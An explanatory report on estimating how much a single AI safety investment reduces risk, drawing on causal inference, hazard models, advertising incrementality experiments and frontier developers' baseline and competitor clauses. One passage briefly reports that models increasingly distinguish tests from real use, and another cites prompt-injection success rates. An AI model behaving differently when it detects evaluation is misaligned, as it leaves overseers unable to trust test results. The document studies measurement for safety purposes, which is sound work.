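# Measuring how much an individual AI safety investment reduces risk

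## What it means for a safety investment to reduce risk

A safety investment is money, staff time or computing power spent on a measure meant to reduce harm from artificial intelligence (AI). AI companies invest in safety when they train a model to refuse dangerous requests or pay people to study how models go wrong. Governments and charitable funders invest through grants. The harms range from fraud and abusive images to mass-casualty weapons and an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Estimating how much risk one investment removes draws on methods from causal inference, engineering risk analysis, forecasting and advertising measurement. Those fields developed mostly apart from AI safety, and the case for applying their methods to it still rests on argument, with little established practice to support it.

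Suppose a company can spend $4 million on a better classifier (a program that screens what users send to a model and what the model sends back), a larger alignment team (researchers who try to make models pursue the goals their developers intend), or an outside audit. It wants to know which would reduce risk most per dollar. The classifier produces a count of blocked attacks, the team a research plan, and the audit a list of findings, but none of these measures how much the investment reduces risk.

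Risk here combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows international safety standards in using "risk mitigation" only for measures that lower the likelihood or severity of harm. This excludes transferring or accepting a risk. For example, insurance against lawsuits protects a company's finances but leaves the harm as likely as before.

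### Cause and counterfactual

The causal effect of an investment is the difference between the world with the investment and the world without it. Only one of these happens, so an analyst has to estimate the other, called the counterfactual. The statistician Jerzy Neyman described this approach for randomized experiments in 1923, and Donald Rubin later extended it to studies without randomization.

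Suppose a company installs a classifier in March and sees no serious misuse by December. The classifier may have stopped three attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, another safeguard might have stopped those attacks anyway, or there may have been no attacks. The record looks the same in each case, but the classifier's causal effect ranges from large to zero.

No one can observe the same case both with and without a safeguard, but randomized experiments can estimate the safeguard's average effect. If a tester assigns the safeguard at random to half of a large set of cases, the two halves should resemble each other in everything else, so the difference between their average outcomes estimates that effect. The experiment does not show what would have happened in any single case. It also needs many cases, which are available when testers study conversations, user accounts or test attacks.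 Testers cannot run such an experiment on a catastrophe that would affect everyone at once, because there is only one world to assign.

Some AI companies already use this kind of subtraction to measure how much risk a new model adds, rather than how much an investment removes. They state their tolerance for risk in terms of the model's "marginal risk". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, defines this as the extent to which a model raises risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. The report adds that small increases can accumulate into a substantial one. A developer that compares each release only with the previous one could find every step acceptable while the total risk keeps rising.

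### Relative and absolute reduction

Suppose a catastrophe has a 2 percent probability over some period, and 10 percent of that risk comes from one pathway, such as a novice building a biological weapon with a model's help. That pathway contributes 0.2 percentage points, so a classifier that halves its risk removes 0.1 percentage points and leaves a total risk of 1.9 percent.

The classifier cuts the risk on its own pathway by 50 percent and the total risk by 5 percent, both of which are relative reductions. The absolute reduction is 0.1 percentage points, or 0.025 points per million dollars at a cost of $4 million. Another measure at the same price removes 0.16 points by cutting the risk on every pathway by only 8 percent. Safeguard tests nearly always yield relative figures for a single pathway, so a buyer who ranks proposals by those figures will tend to overpay for strong protection against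 pathways that contribute little to the total risk.

To convert the relative figure into the absolute one, the buyer needs to know the size of the whole risk and the pathway's share of it. Both are much harder to obtain than the classifier's test score.

### Hazard and how it adds up

A single probability such as 2 percent leaves out timing, which matters when safeguards arrive late, wear out or protect future models. Analysts account for timing with a hazard, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of rules for slowing AI development, gives a simple example. A hazard of 0.01 a month over twelve months adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12. A cumulative hazard H corresponds to a probability of 1 − e^(−H), so the chance of a catastrophe during those twelve months is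 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly less than 12 percent because each month's hazard applies only if no catastrophe has already happened.

How much a safeguard reduces risk depends on how long it keeps working. A safeguard that halves this hazard for the whole year lowers the probability from 11.3 to 5.8 percent. If attackers find a way around it after six months, the cumulative hazard for the year is 0.09 and the probability is 8.6 percent, so the reduction is about half what a test on the safeguard's first day would have suggested.

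Working with hazards also avoids overstating the reduction in risk when risk is high. Gan's scenario uses a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, about a full-speed run from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. That probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.386. Halving the hazard from a pathway that contributes a tenth of this total removes 5 percent of the hazard and lowers the probability to 73.2 percent, a fall of 1.8 points. Taking 5 percent off the probability directly would give a fall of 3.75 points. The true fall is smaller because a world that avoids catastrophe by one pathway can still suffer it by another, and often does when the overall risk is 75 percent.

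A second model shows how much the choice of scale can change how large a result looks. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) assumes that a 12-month pause would lower the same 75 percent risk to 40 percent. That is a drop of 35 percentage points, a 47 percent cut in probability, and a 63 percent cut in cumulative hazard. In a world that starts with a 2 percent risk, the same 63 percent cut in hazard removes about 1.3 points. People who disagree about the starting risk can therefore agree about how well a measure works and still differ nearly thirtyfold on how much risk it removes. The disagreement may matter less to someone who only has to rank options. In that model, changing the starting probability while holding the proportional cut fixed changes the risk levels but not the comparisons between policies.

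Gan also uses a distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom between state hazard and step hazard. State hazard builds up each month that a model of a given capability is in the world. Step hazard comes with each advance to a stronger model, however fast the advance. Monitoring deployed models would mostly lower state hazard, and testing new models more carefully before use would mostly lower step hazard. Slowing development without changing anything else adds months of state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged.

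### Total, average and marginal reduction

The company with $4 million already has safeguards in place, so it needs to know the marginal risk reduction. This is how much the probability or expected size of a harm falls when the company adds one more investment to those safeguards. The total reduction is how much all the investments together lower that probability or expected size, and the average reduction is the total divided by the number of investments or by their cost.

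The classifier example shows how the three can differ. Suppose the company adds a second and then a third classifier, and each halves the remaining risk on the 0.2-point pathway.

| Classifiers in place | Risk left on the pathway (points) | Total reduction | Average per classifier | Marginal reduction from the latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.050 | 0.150 | 0.075 | 0.050 |
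| 3 | 0.025 | 0.175 | 0.058 | 0.025 |

A fourth classifier would remove 0.0125 points, but a manager going by the average of the first three would expect it to remove about 0.058. However many classifiers are added, together they can't remove more than the 0.2 points the pathway carried at the start. The table is also based on the generous assumption that each new classifier works as well on the attacks earlier ones missed as on attacks in general. Classifiers trained on similar data would probably miss many of the same attacks.

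One safety measure can also make another more valuable. A measure that looks useless by itself may reduce risk considerably once another is in place, as when a company logs conversations and only later hires people to read the logs. The marginal risk reduction from an investment therefore depends on what else is in place, and an estimate of it can go out of date even if the investment doesn't change.

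### What the money buys

A deployed safeguard is the simplest case. It acts on a particular system, someone can usually switch it off, and its effect begins when it goes live. Ziosi and colleagues sort such measures by whether they act on the training data, the model, the system built around the model, or the wider ecosystem. Older safety engineering ranks inherently safe designs above guards and protective devices, and ranks both above warnings, because guards fail and people ignore instructions. Ziosi and colleagues doubt that this ranking holds for AI. If it did, a buyer could choose sensibly without measuring much. Filtering dangerous material out of training data is the closest equivalent to inherently safe design, and the evidence they review suggests that it can keep a model from learning complex scientific subjects but is less effective against simpler tendencies such as toxic language.

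A safety research programme reduces risk only after a delay, by producing knowledge that may lower the hazard of many later models or of none. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) contains a calibrated model in which a year of safety research, at a developer's usual share of computing power, multiplies the hazard at every later level of capability by about 0.36. Only part of this 64 percent cut is due to the computing power, because the calibration assumes that half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power. Without it, the year would still have multiplied the hazard by about 0.60, so providing it lowers the multiplier from 0.60 to 0.36, a cut of 40 percent. Returns also diminish, since quadrupling the share of computing power makes learning only 1.5 times as fast. All of these values are assumed, because nobody has measured how much safety research reduces hazard.

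The effect of a grant also depends on what the recipient would have done without it. They might have found the money elsewhere, or done something nearly as useful anyway. An audit lowers risk only if its findings change what the company does. Auditors also lack good tools. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026), which concerns child sexual abuse material, lists how outside auditors can assess whether a safeguard works as an open problem, and notes that companies may have little incentive to give them the access they need.

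### Where the evidence comes from

The second update to the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, published in November 2025 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the overall effectiveness of current safeguards was uncertain because shared metrics and evaluation methods were limited. The February 2026 edition (Bengio and colleagues, 2026) still describes evidence on real-world effectiveness as limited, and lists how to measure the severity and prevalence of emerging risks among the things researchers do not yet know. It also notes that developers cannot give the robust, quantified assurances that mature safety-critical industries often require.

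Most leading AI developers decide whether a model needs extra protections by checking whether it has crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to help a novice make a weapon. Their published safety frameworks typically set no numerical limit on risk, so a company can fully comply with its framework without estimating how much risk a safeguard removes.

An estimate has to come from some mixture of experiments, risk models, expert judgement and records of past incidents. Experiments give the cleanest comparisons, but usually on the narrowest outcomes. The November update by Bengio and colleagues collected developers' own figures for models released up to mid-2025. Attackers succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts at prompt injection, a technique that uses specially written inputs to get around safeguards. A tester can repeat such attacks with a safeguard switched off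 to measure how much it changes their success rate. This comparison does not show how many people would attack, or how often a successful attack would lead to harm. Models have also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which weakens any experiment that depends on the model behaving as it normally would.

A risk model supplies the missing links by setting out the steps from an attempt to a harm and assigning a probability to each. Engineers in other industries have long built such models, and researchers have begun to adapt them to advanced AI. The inputs are the difficult part. According to Ziosi and colleagues, researchers have not yet worked out how to combine test results, usage data, incident reports and uplift studies into one model that can guide a decision. Uplift studies measure how much access to an AI system raises a person's chance of succeeding at a harmful task.

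When data are lacking, experts estimate the numbers, sometimes through structured methods such as Delphi, in which a panel works towards agreement over several rounds of questionnaires. The fall from 75 to 40 percent in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* is one such estimate. This input determines how productive safety research is in the model, so the model's results are not evidence that safety research is productive. The equations do show what else follows if the estimate is right.

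Incident records are valuable because they concern real harm. But they are limited, because reporting is patchy and companies seldom link incidents to the safeguards that were running at the time. Bengio and colleagues cite an OECD analysis of 20 organizations, few of which systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real-world outcomes. For the worst harms, there may be no recorded incidents at all, which is about as consistent with good luck as with effective safeguards.

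Advertising is a useful comparison because its effects are also mixed with those of everything else that influences the outcome. Advertisers have spent decades learning to distinguish the sales an advert caused from those that merely followed it. The comparison is weakest in the outcomes being measured, because a retailer can count thousands of purchases a day, while the catastrophes that safety investments are most meant to prevent are rare or have never happened.

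## How advertisers separate the sales an advert caused from the sales it is credited with

A retailer can usually tell who clicked on one of its adverts and later bought something, but it has no direct way to tell which of them would have bought anyway. Advertisers call a purchase incremental if it would not have happened without the advert, and they have developed several ways to estimate how many purchases are incremental.

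Lewis and Wong's *Incrementality Bidding & Attribution* (2018) models the average number of purchases by a person who sees x adverts as α + βx, where α is the number that person would make without advertising and β is the number each advert adds. The adverts cause βx purchases, so they should get βx / (α + βx) of the credit. Suppose ten people in a thousand would buy a pair of boots without advertising, and eleven buy after a campaign. The campaign caused one of the eleven purchases, so a company that credits it with all eleven overstates its effect elevenfold.

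Lewis and Wong advise companies to budget by the number of extra purchases rather than by lift, the percentage increase over the baseline. A thousand extra purchases are worth the same to a retailer whether they come on top of 1,000 sales or 10,000. Companies should likewise compare safeguards by their absolute reductions in risk.

### Attribution rules

An attribution rule starts with a purchase and divides the credit among the adverts that came before it. Last-click attribution gives all the credit to the last advert the buyer clicked, provided the click came within a set period before the purchase, such as seven days. Multi-touch attribution spreads the credit over several contacts, such as a video advert, an email and a search result. Some companies divide it in fixed fractions, while others use the Shapley value, which is a contributor's average added effect over every order in which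 the contributors could have been added.

Either rule can credit an advert with a purchase it did not cause. Advertisers and the software that delivers their adverts both target people who seem likely to buy. Someone who has already put boots in an online basket may see an advert for those boots, click on it because it is the quickest way back to the shop, and pay. Last-click attribution would credit the advert, and multi-touch attribution might split the credit between the advert and an earlier email, although the buyer might have come back without either. *Advertising Measurement* (2026), a course text from the University of California, San Diego, points out that multi-touch systems assume the recorded contacts are the only causes of purchases. These systems also often leave out people who did not buy.

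Attribution can give an advert too little credit as well. *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* (Konitzer, 2026) describes shoppers who discover a product on a video app but buy it from a large marketplace they trust more. The marketplace doesn't report the sale to the app, so the app gets no credit. If 30 percent of buyers do this, the advertiser sees only 70 percent of the sales that its adverts on the app caused. In Konitzer's model, if demand rises with the square root of spending, an advertiser that sets its budget by measured returns would then spend about half of what it should on the app. Konitzer works for GrowthLoop, which sells an alternative to attribution, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on that.

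A count of blocked attacks would also leave out attackers who gave up because the developer had filtered dangerous material out of the model's training data and the model could not help them.

### Marketing-mix models

A marketing-mix model works from totals, without records of individuals. An analyst collects three to five years of weekly or monthly sales, usually for many regions, along with spending on each type of advertising, then uses regression to estimate how sales change with each type of spending. The analyst usually adjusts for seasons, trends and the wider economy, and allows for diminishing returns and for effects that linger after a campaign. Total sales include purchases made on a marketplace, so these models avoid the gap that Konitzer describes in attribution.

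But companies don't spend at random. A surfboard maker advertises in San Diego because people there buy surfboards, and an analyst may mistake the high sales there for an effect of the adverts. Many companies set their advertising budget as a percentage of sales, so higher sales cause higher spending. Konitzer adds that a marketplace can sell more sponsored listings when more shoppers arrive, so a mix model may credit the marketplace with demand that adverts elsewhere created. According to *Advertising Measurement*, the estimates are causal only if someone has randomized some of the spending.

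A regression of harm on safety spending would probably be biased in the opposite direction. Companies are likely to spend more on safeguards as their models become more dangerous, so safety spending could appear to increase harm.

### Holdouts and ghost ads

An advertiser can estimate how many sales would have happened without the advert by withholding it from people chosen at random. The platform, the company selling the advertising space, assigns each user to a treatment group that can see the advert or a holdout that cannot. It then runs the campaign as usual and counts purchases in both groups.

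Many people in the treatment group never see the advert, because they don't go online that week or because another advertiser bids more for the space. The simplest analysis, called intent-to-treat, compares everyone in the treatment group with everyone in the holdout. It is unbiased, but the people the advert never reached add only noise. According to *Ghost Ads* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2016), the share of users who see the advert can be 3 percent or less. At 3 percent, an intent-to-treat test needs roughly 33 times as many users to be as precise as one that compares only the people reached with the people in the holdout who would have been reached. This assumes that purchases vary as much among the people reached as among everyone else.

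Those counterparts are hard to find. An analyst can't compare the people who saw the advert with the whole holdout, because people who see adverts tend to spend more time online and the delivery software has selected them as likely buyers.

An older solution is to show the holdout an unrelated advert, often for a charity, and compare the people who see it with the people in the treatment group who see the real advert. Johnson and colleagues give the example of showing adverts for expensive shoes to the treatment group and adverts for a sea turtle rescue organization to the holdout. This adds the expense of the charity's adverts. The comparison also fails if the delivery software selects the people most likely to respond to each advert, because it will show the shoe adverts to people who like shoes and the turtle adverts to people who like turtles. About two thirds of spending on online display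 adverts used software of this kind when Johnson and colleagues wrote.

Ghost ads solve both problems. When a user in the holdout opens a page, the platform runs its usual auction without the advertiser's bid and shows whichever advert wins. It also runs a simulated auction that includes the bid. If the advertiser wins the simulated auction, the platform records a "ghost ad" to mark that the user would have seen the advert at that moment. The analyst then compares treatment users who saw the advert with holdout users who have a ghost ad. Nobody pays for a charity advert, and holdout users see the adverts that would have appeared without the campaign, including those from rivals.

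Many websites can refuse an advert that the platform suggests, and the platform can't know which of its ghost ads a site would have refused. Johnson and colleagues therefore use "predicted" ghost ads. The platform runs the simulated auction for users in both groups before it settles the real one, and the analyst compares the users in each group who were due to see the advert, whether or not they did.

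An experiment on Google's display network measured the effect of a sports retailer's campaign, which targeted people who had already looked at its products. Critics of such campaigns suspect that most of these people would have come back anyway. The adverts raised visits to the retailer's site by 17 percent and purchases by 11 percent, so they did cause some of the sales credited to them.

### Regional experiments and the eBay shutdown

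Privacy laws and limits on tracking have made it harder to follow individual users from an advert to a purchase. In *Measuring Ad Effectiveness Using Geo Experiments* (2011), Vaver and Koehler proposed randomizing regions instead of people. The advertiser divides a country into regions, raises, cuts or stops its spending in some chosen at random, and compares total sales there with total sales elsewhere. As *Trimmed Match Design for Randomized Paired Geo Experiments* (2021) explains, the advertiser needs only sales and spending by region, not data about users.

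The drawback is that a country has far fewer regions than people, and the regions differ from one another. In *Estimating Ad Effectiveness using Geo Experiments in a Time-Based Regression Framework*, Kerman, Wang and Vaver (2017) found Vaver and Koehler's original analysis less suitable, or unusable, where few regions are available, as in small countries. In *Meridian GeoX*, Jiao, Li and Sinn (2026) still list the cost of overcoming differences between regions as one of the method's two main obstacles.

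eBay provided the best-known example of what such tests can reveal. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, ran a series of large experiments on the company's paid search adverts, some of which switched the adverts off in randomly chosen US cities. When eBay stopped paying for adverts beside searches for its own name, people clicked on the free link to eBay instead. As *Advertising Measurement* recounts, the sales that eBay attributed to adverts fell, but its actual sales did not.

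Adverts beside other searches did influence new and infrequent customers. But most of the money went on adverts clicked by frequent customers, who would have bought just as much without them, so the average return was negative. An attribution report would have shown a positive return, because frequent customers often clicked an advert and then bought something.

The result did not hold for every company. *Advertising Measurement* describes a later study on Microsoft's Bing, which found that adverts shown on searches for a company's own name protected a good deal of its traffic when competitors were also bidding on that name. The same advert can therefore be worthless or valuable depending on what rivals do. Similarly, an AI safeguard's effect depends on what attackers try and how quickly they adapt.

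Another follow-up found that after the eBay study became public, some other advertisers stopped advertising on search and most of the rest carried on as before, but they did not start running more experiments. *Advertising Measurement* suggests this is because agencies often earn more when clients spend more, and marketing departments have to justify their own budgets. A safety team that reports its own count of blocked attacks has a similar incentive to prefer a flattering number.

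### Noise in sales figures

Randomization removes bias, but the estimate can still be too imprecise to use. In *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2013) analysed 25 online experiments in which large US retailers and financial firms spent a total of $2.8 million on adverts. Most campaigns reached hundreds of thousands or millions of people.

They worked through a typical retail campaign that costs 14 cents per person, for a retailer that keeps half of each sale as gross profit. To earn a 25 percent return, the campaign has to raise sales by 35 cents per person. Sales over the period average $7 per person, but most people buy nothing and a few spend a lot, so the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals differ, is $75. The experimenter has to detect a 35-cent difference amid that variation.

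The size of the signal relative to the noise is given by the t-statistic:

t = √(N/2) × (difference in average sales ÷ standard deviation)

Here N is the number of people in each group. With a million people in each group, the expected t is 3.30, and the experiment would detect that the adverts had some effect about 95 percent of the time. With 100,000, the expected t is 1.04, and the experiment would miss the effect 74 percent of the time.

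Finding out whether the campaign was profitable is much harder. It breaks even if it raises sales by 28 cents, so the experimenter has to distinguish 35 cents from 28 rather than from zero. The difference to detect is then 7 cents instead of 35, and because the number of people required grows with the inverse square of the difference, the experiment must be 25 times as big. By the formula above, an expected t of 3 takes about 830,000 people in each group to show that the adverts raised sales, and about 21 million in each group to show that they were profitable.

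Only three of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a 50 percent return from breaking even, and none could do so for a 10 percent return. In the published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), Lewis and Rao report that the median confidence interval for the return was more than 100 percentage points wide. So a company with an estimated return of 20 percent could not rule out a loss of 30 percent or a gain of 70 percent.

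Rare outcomes made returns even harder to measure. The median retail experiment would have had to be 61 times as large to detect a 10 percent return. For the financial firms, where roughly one person in a thousand opened an account, the median experiment would have had to be 1,241 times as large.

### Adjusting for who sees the advert

Because these experiments are so demanding, companies have a reason to look for an alternative in the data they already hold. They can compare people who saw an advert with similar people who did not, and adjust for the differences between them.

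Lewis and Rao explain why the adjustment would have to be almost perfect. Suppose showing an advert to one person costs half a cent and each extra purchase brings $30 of profit. To break even, the advert must persuade one person in 6,000 to buy. If the people who saw it were already one percentage point more likely to buy than those who did not, that difference would be 60 times as large as the break-even effect.

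Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (*Close Enough?*, 2022) tested whether the adjustment works when the data are unusually good. They used 663 experiments that advertisers had run on Facebook, with a median size of about 7.3 million users. The holdout in each experiment gave a benchmark for the advert's effect. They then set the holdout aside and tried to recover the same effect from the treatment group alone, by comparing users who saw the advert with users who did not.

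The researchers had more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user, including age, interests, past activity and Facebook's own estimate of how likely that user was to respond. They used two methods. Propensity score matching compares users who saw the advert with users who did not but had a similar estimated chance of seeing it. Double machine learning, a newer technique, uses predictions of both exposure and purchase to remove the influence of user characteristics. The table gives the median lift for each stage of shopping.

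| Outcome | Experiments | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Even the better method gave a median effect on final steps nearly five times the median measured in the experiments. Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the models, although few advertisers would have better data. Facebook holds an auction each time it has a chance to show someone an advert, and the outcome depends on details of that moment that platforms typically don't store.

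Safety teams would face the same difficulty if they compared accounts that a monitoring system had flagged with those it had not. The flagged accounts would probably go on to cause more harm even if flagging reduced it, because the system flags accounts that behave suspiciously.

### Using experiments to correct cheaper measures

A platform that has run many experiments can use them to predict the results of experiments it hasn't run. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2026) did this with 2,226 of Meta's advertising experiments in *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*.

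In PIE, each experiment is one training example. The inputs describe the campaign, and include facts known in advance, such as its budget and industry, and facts known only afterwards, such as the share of users who saw the advert, their average purchases and the number of last-click conversions. The output is the effect per dollar that the experiment measured. Gordon and colleagues trained a random forest, a standard model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict this effect from the inputs. A company can then use the trained model to estimate the effect per dollar of a campaign that had no holdout.

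Last-click conversions measure an advert's effect poorly, but they can still help a model estimate it. If campaigns of a certain kind usually get credit for three times the purchases they cause, the model can learn to correct for that, because its training data includes the true figures from experiments.

The researchers judged the predictions by R², the share of the variation between campaigns that the predictions account for. On experiments not used in training, PIE scored 0.88 and seven-day last-click attribution scored 0.19. The gap was smaller for a manager deciding whether a campaign had cleared a given threshold. PIE led to a different decision from the experiment in 8 to 12 percent of cases, and last-click attribution did so in 12 to 20 percent. Many campaigns are far enough from the threshold that even a bad estimate leads to the right choice.

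PIE needs a lot of experiments to train on: its R² was 0.37 with 50 and 0.72 with 400. R² also fell to 0.72 for advertisers that were absent from the training data, and dropped by about 21 percentage points when the model predicted across campaign years. The drop across years would be a serious problem in AI safety, where the models, attacks and safeguards can change within months. Gordon and colleagues warn against assuming the same accuracy on another platform. Moakler works at Meta, and the other two researchers have posts at Amazon, which uses a version of PIE in its advertising business.

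A company with fewer experiments can use them to correct its attribution figures. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Attributed, But Not Incremental*, describe a system that TikTok uses for adverts meant to attract new users. Some of the people whom TikTok credits to an advert would have joined on their own or through another channel. Li and colleagues call this cannibalization and define its rate as:

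C = 1 − (new users the adverts caused ÷ new users credited to them)

In the examples, the number of users credited to adverts was 179 to 334 percent higher than the number that experiments showed had joined because of them. This implies that 64 to 77 percent of the credited users would have joined anyway.

TikTok's experiments cover only some channels for some of the time, so the system uses them to fit a model that predicts each channel's true effect on each day. The model's inputs include the season, the intensity of the campaign and measures that track how many people are joining without adverts. The system subtracts the estimated cannibalization from the channel's credit, then spreads this deduction across individual campaigns. The team tested each version on later experiments not used for fitting. Across 18 rounds in up to eight markets, the correction cut the error of raw attribution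 by 91 percent.

The figures for individual campaigns are less trustworthy because no experiment measured them separately. Li and colleagues describe them as allocations, not causal effects. The researchers also report that cannibalization fell by about 15 percentage points after TikTok adjusted its spending, but they give no comparison group, so other changes may account for some of the fall.

### What could carry over to AI safety

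These methods depend on four conditions to varying degrees. The analyst needs many units, such as users or regions, and outcomes that happen often enough to count. Someone has to assign the advert or safeguard at random, or at least have done so in enough past cases to correct the estimates for the rest. Finally, there should be little interference, meaning that treating one unit hardly changes what happens to the others.

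Safety work comes closest to meeting these conditions when the outcome is everyday misuse of a widely used model. Such a model may have millions of users, and attempts to get around its safeguards are common. Random assignment is easy in a laboratory test, but in live use it means leaving some people without a protection. Interference is a bigger problem than in most advertising, because an attacker who finds a way around a classifier can share it, and a banned user can open another account or switch to another company's model.

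The counterparts in the table are proposals based on analogy, and the ratings are judgements about everyday misuse. For catastrophes, no row meets the condition that outcomes are frequent.

| Advertising method | Possible safety counterpart | Many units | Frequent outcomes | Random assignment | Little interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-click or multi-touch attribution | Credit each blocked attack to the safeguards that acted on it | Met | Met | Not met, so the result is credit and not effect | Partly met |
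| Marketing-mix model | Regress monthly reports of harm on companies' safety spending | Not met: few companies | Partly met: patchy reporting | Not met | Not met: misusers change companies |
| User holdout | Withhold a classifier from random test conversations or accounts | Met | Met | Met in tests, harder in live use | Met in tests, partly in live use |
| Ghost ads | Run a classifier silently on a random holdout and log what it would have blocked | Met | Met | Harder: needs a live holdout | Partly met |
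| Regional experiment | Introduce a safeguard first in randomly chosen countries | Partly met | Partly met | Possible | Partly met: users can disguise their location |
| Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation | Predict an untested safeguard's effect from past safeguard experiments | Not met: may need hundreds of comparable experiments | Met in tests | Met in tests | Partly met |
| Experiment-corrected attribution | Reduce the count of blocked attacks by the share that would have failed anyway | Met for the counts, but needs repeated experiments | Met | Partly met | Partly met |

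## Choosing the baseline, the outcome and the unit of investment

Before comparing the world with a safeguard to the world without it, an analyst has to decide what else to assume about those worlds. Often the most important assumption is which other AI models people can use, because someone who can't get dangerous help from one model may get it from another.

Suppose a company adds a classifier that blocks 100 units of harm a month on its own model. A unit could be a million dollars stolen, and the count includes only harm that the attackers could not have done without AI. If 70 percent of the blocked attackers move to another model and succeed half as often there, 35 units of harm return (100 × 0.7 × 0.5) and the classifier prevents 65. In general, a safeguard that blocks B units of harm prevents

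B × (1 − m × s)

where m is the share of blocked attackers who move and s is their success rate on the new model as a fraction of their rate on the old one. The table applies the formula to three baselines, using invented numbers.

| Other AI in the baseline | Attackers who move | Relative success | Harm that returns | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | n/a | 0 | 100 |
| Models that are weaker or fairly well protected | 70% | 50% | 35 | 65 |
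| A rival's equally capable model with weak safeguards | 90% | 100% | 90 | 10 |

The classifier works equally well in every row. The company's logs would show 100 units blocked each time, because they don't record what attackers do after they leave. To find out how much the classifier reduces risk today, an analyst has to use the row that matches the models attackers can access.

### Baselines in current use

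AI companies mostly use baselines to judge how much risk a new model adds, but the choice of baseline also affects how much a safeguard appears to be worth. A safeguard can't remove more risk than its model adds, so it will appear worthless if the baseline makes the model appear to add no risk.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a paper from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes two common baselines. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper reviews developers' safety policies and finds that the policies don't consistently specify which baseline they use. It recommends that developers name their baseline, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce total risk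 by the time it becomes unacceptable.

An advantage of a pre-AI baseline is that historical data exist for it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses past incidents, other statistics and expert review to estimate the risk when nobody uses language models, then adds the models' effect. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. It defines marginal risk as the difference in risk between a world where attackers get no significant benefit from AI and one where all of them use it fully. That difference is useful for judging AI as a whole, but it overstates the risk that a single company's safeguard can remove.

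Loss of control has no such baseline, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges. It cannot happen without AI, so the marginal risk equals the total risk.

Post-AI baselines are harder to define. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that "current AI" may or may not include the company's own earlier models.

### How small increases add up

A post-AI baseline moves with every release. Suppose a developer releases ten models, each of which adds 0.1 percentage points to the probability of a catastrophe compared with the one before. If the developer compares each model only with its predecessor, it reports an increase of only 0.1 points each time, although the ten models together add a full point. If the developer had promised to stop before adding more than 0.25 points, these comparisons would never have triggered the limit, whereas a fixed baseline would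 have triggered it at the third model.

Percentage limits can let risk grow even faster. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily make total risk from AI grow exponentially. If each release may be 10 percent riskier than the last, ten releases can multiply the risk by about 2.6.

The same ratchet can make a safeguard look less valuable than it could be. Suppose a safeguard halves the risk added by any model it covers. It removes 0.05 points if it covers only the tenth model, because attackers can fall back on the ninth, and 0.5 points if it covers all ten. The company can get the larger reduction only if it still controls its old models. It can quickly withdraw a closed model, which people use through the company's servers, but it can't recall an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone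 can download and run. For this reason, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* rejects comparing an open-weight release only with the previous one.

A baseline with a fixed date avoids the ratchet, because later models can't make a test against it easier to pass. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the safety framework of the company that develops the Claude models, uses such a baseline in its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses that threshold if it lets a well-funded team do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred or so leading specialists. A footnote gives the example of comparing against a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023.

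### Comparing with competitors

Some companies also reserve the right to weaken their safeguards if a competitor's are weak. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined the frameworks that thirteen organizations had published by October 2025 and found that at least six companies referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

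The clauses varied a good deal. Microsoft and Amazon only compared what their models add against other available tools, which might include rival models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), as Williams and colleagues quote it, went much further by allowing OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support that claim.

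The bottom row of the table supports including such clauses. When a rival's model is just as capable and barely protected, the classifier costs as much as before but prevents only a tenth of the harm it blocks, because the rest happens through the rival's model. The company might reduce risk more by spending the money on something else. Strict safeguards can also slow a careful company down and let a careless one gain customers.

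Anthropic has since made a broader version of this argument. Its 2025 policy allowed it to lower safeguards if a rival had passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, reasoning that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small. The version in force since July 2026 no longer commits the company to reducing its models' absolute risk to an acceptable level regardless of what others do. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

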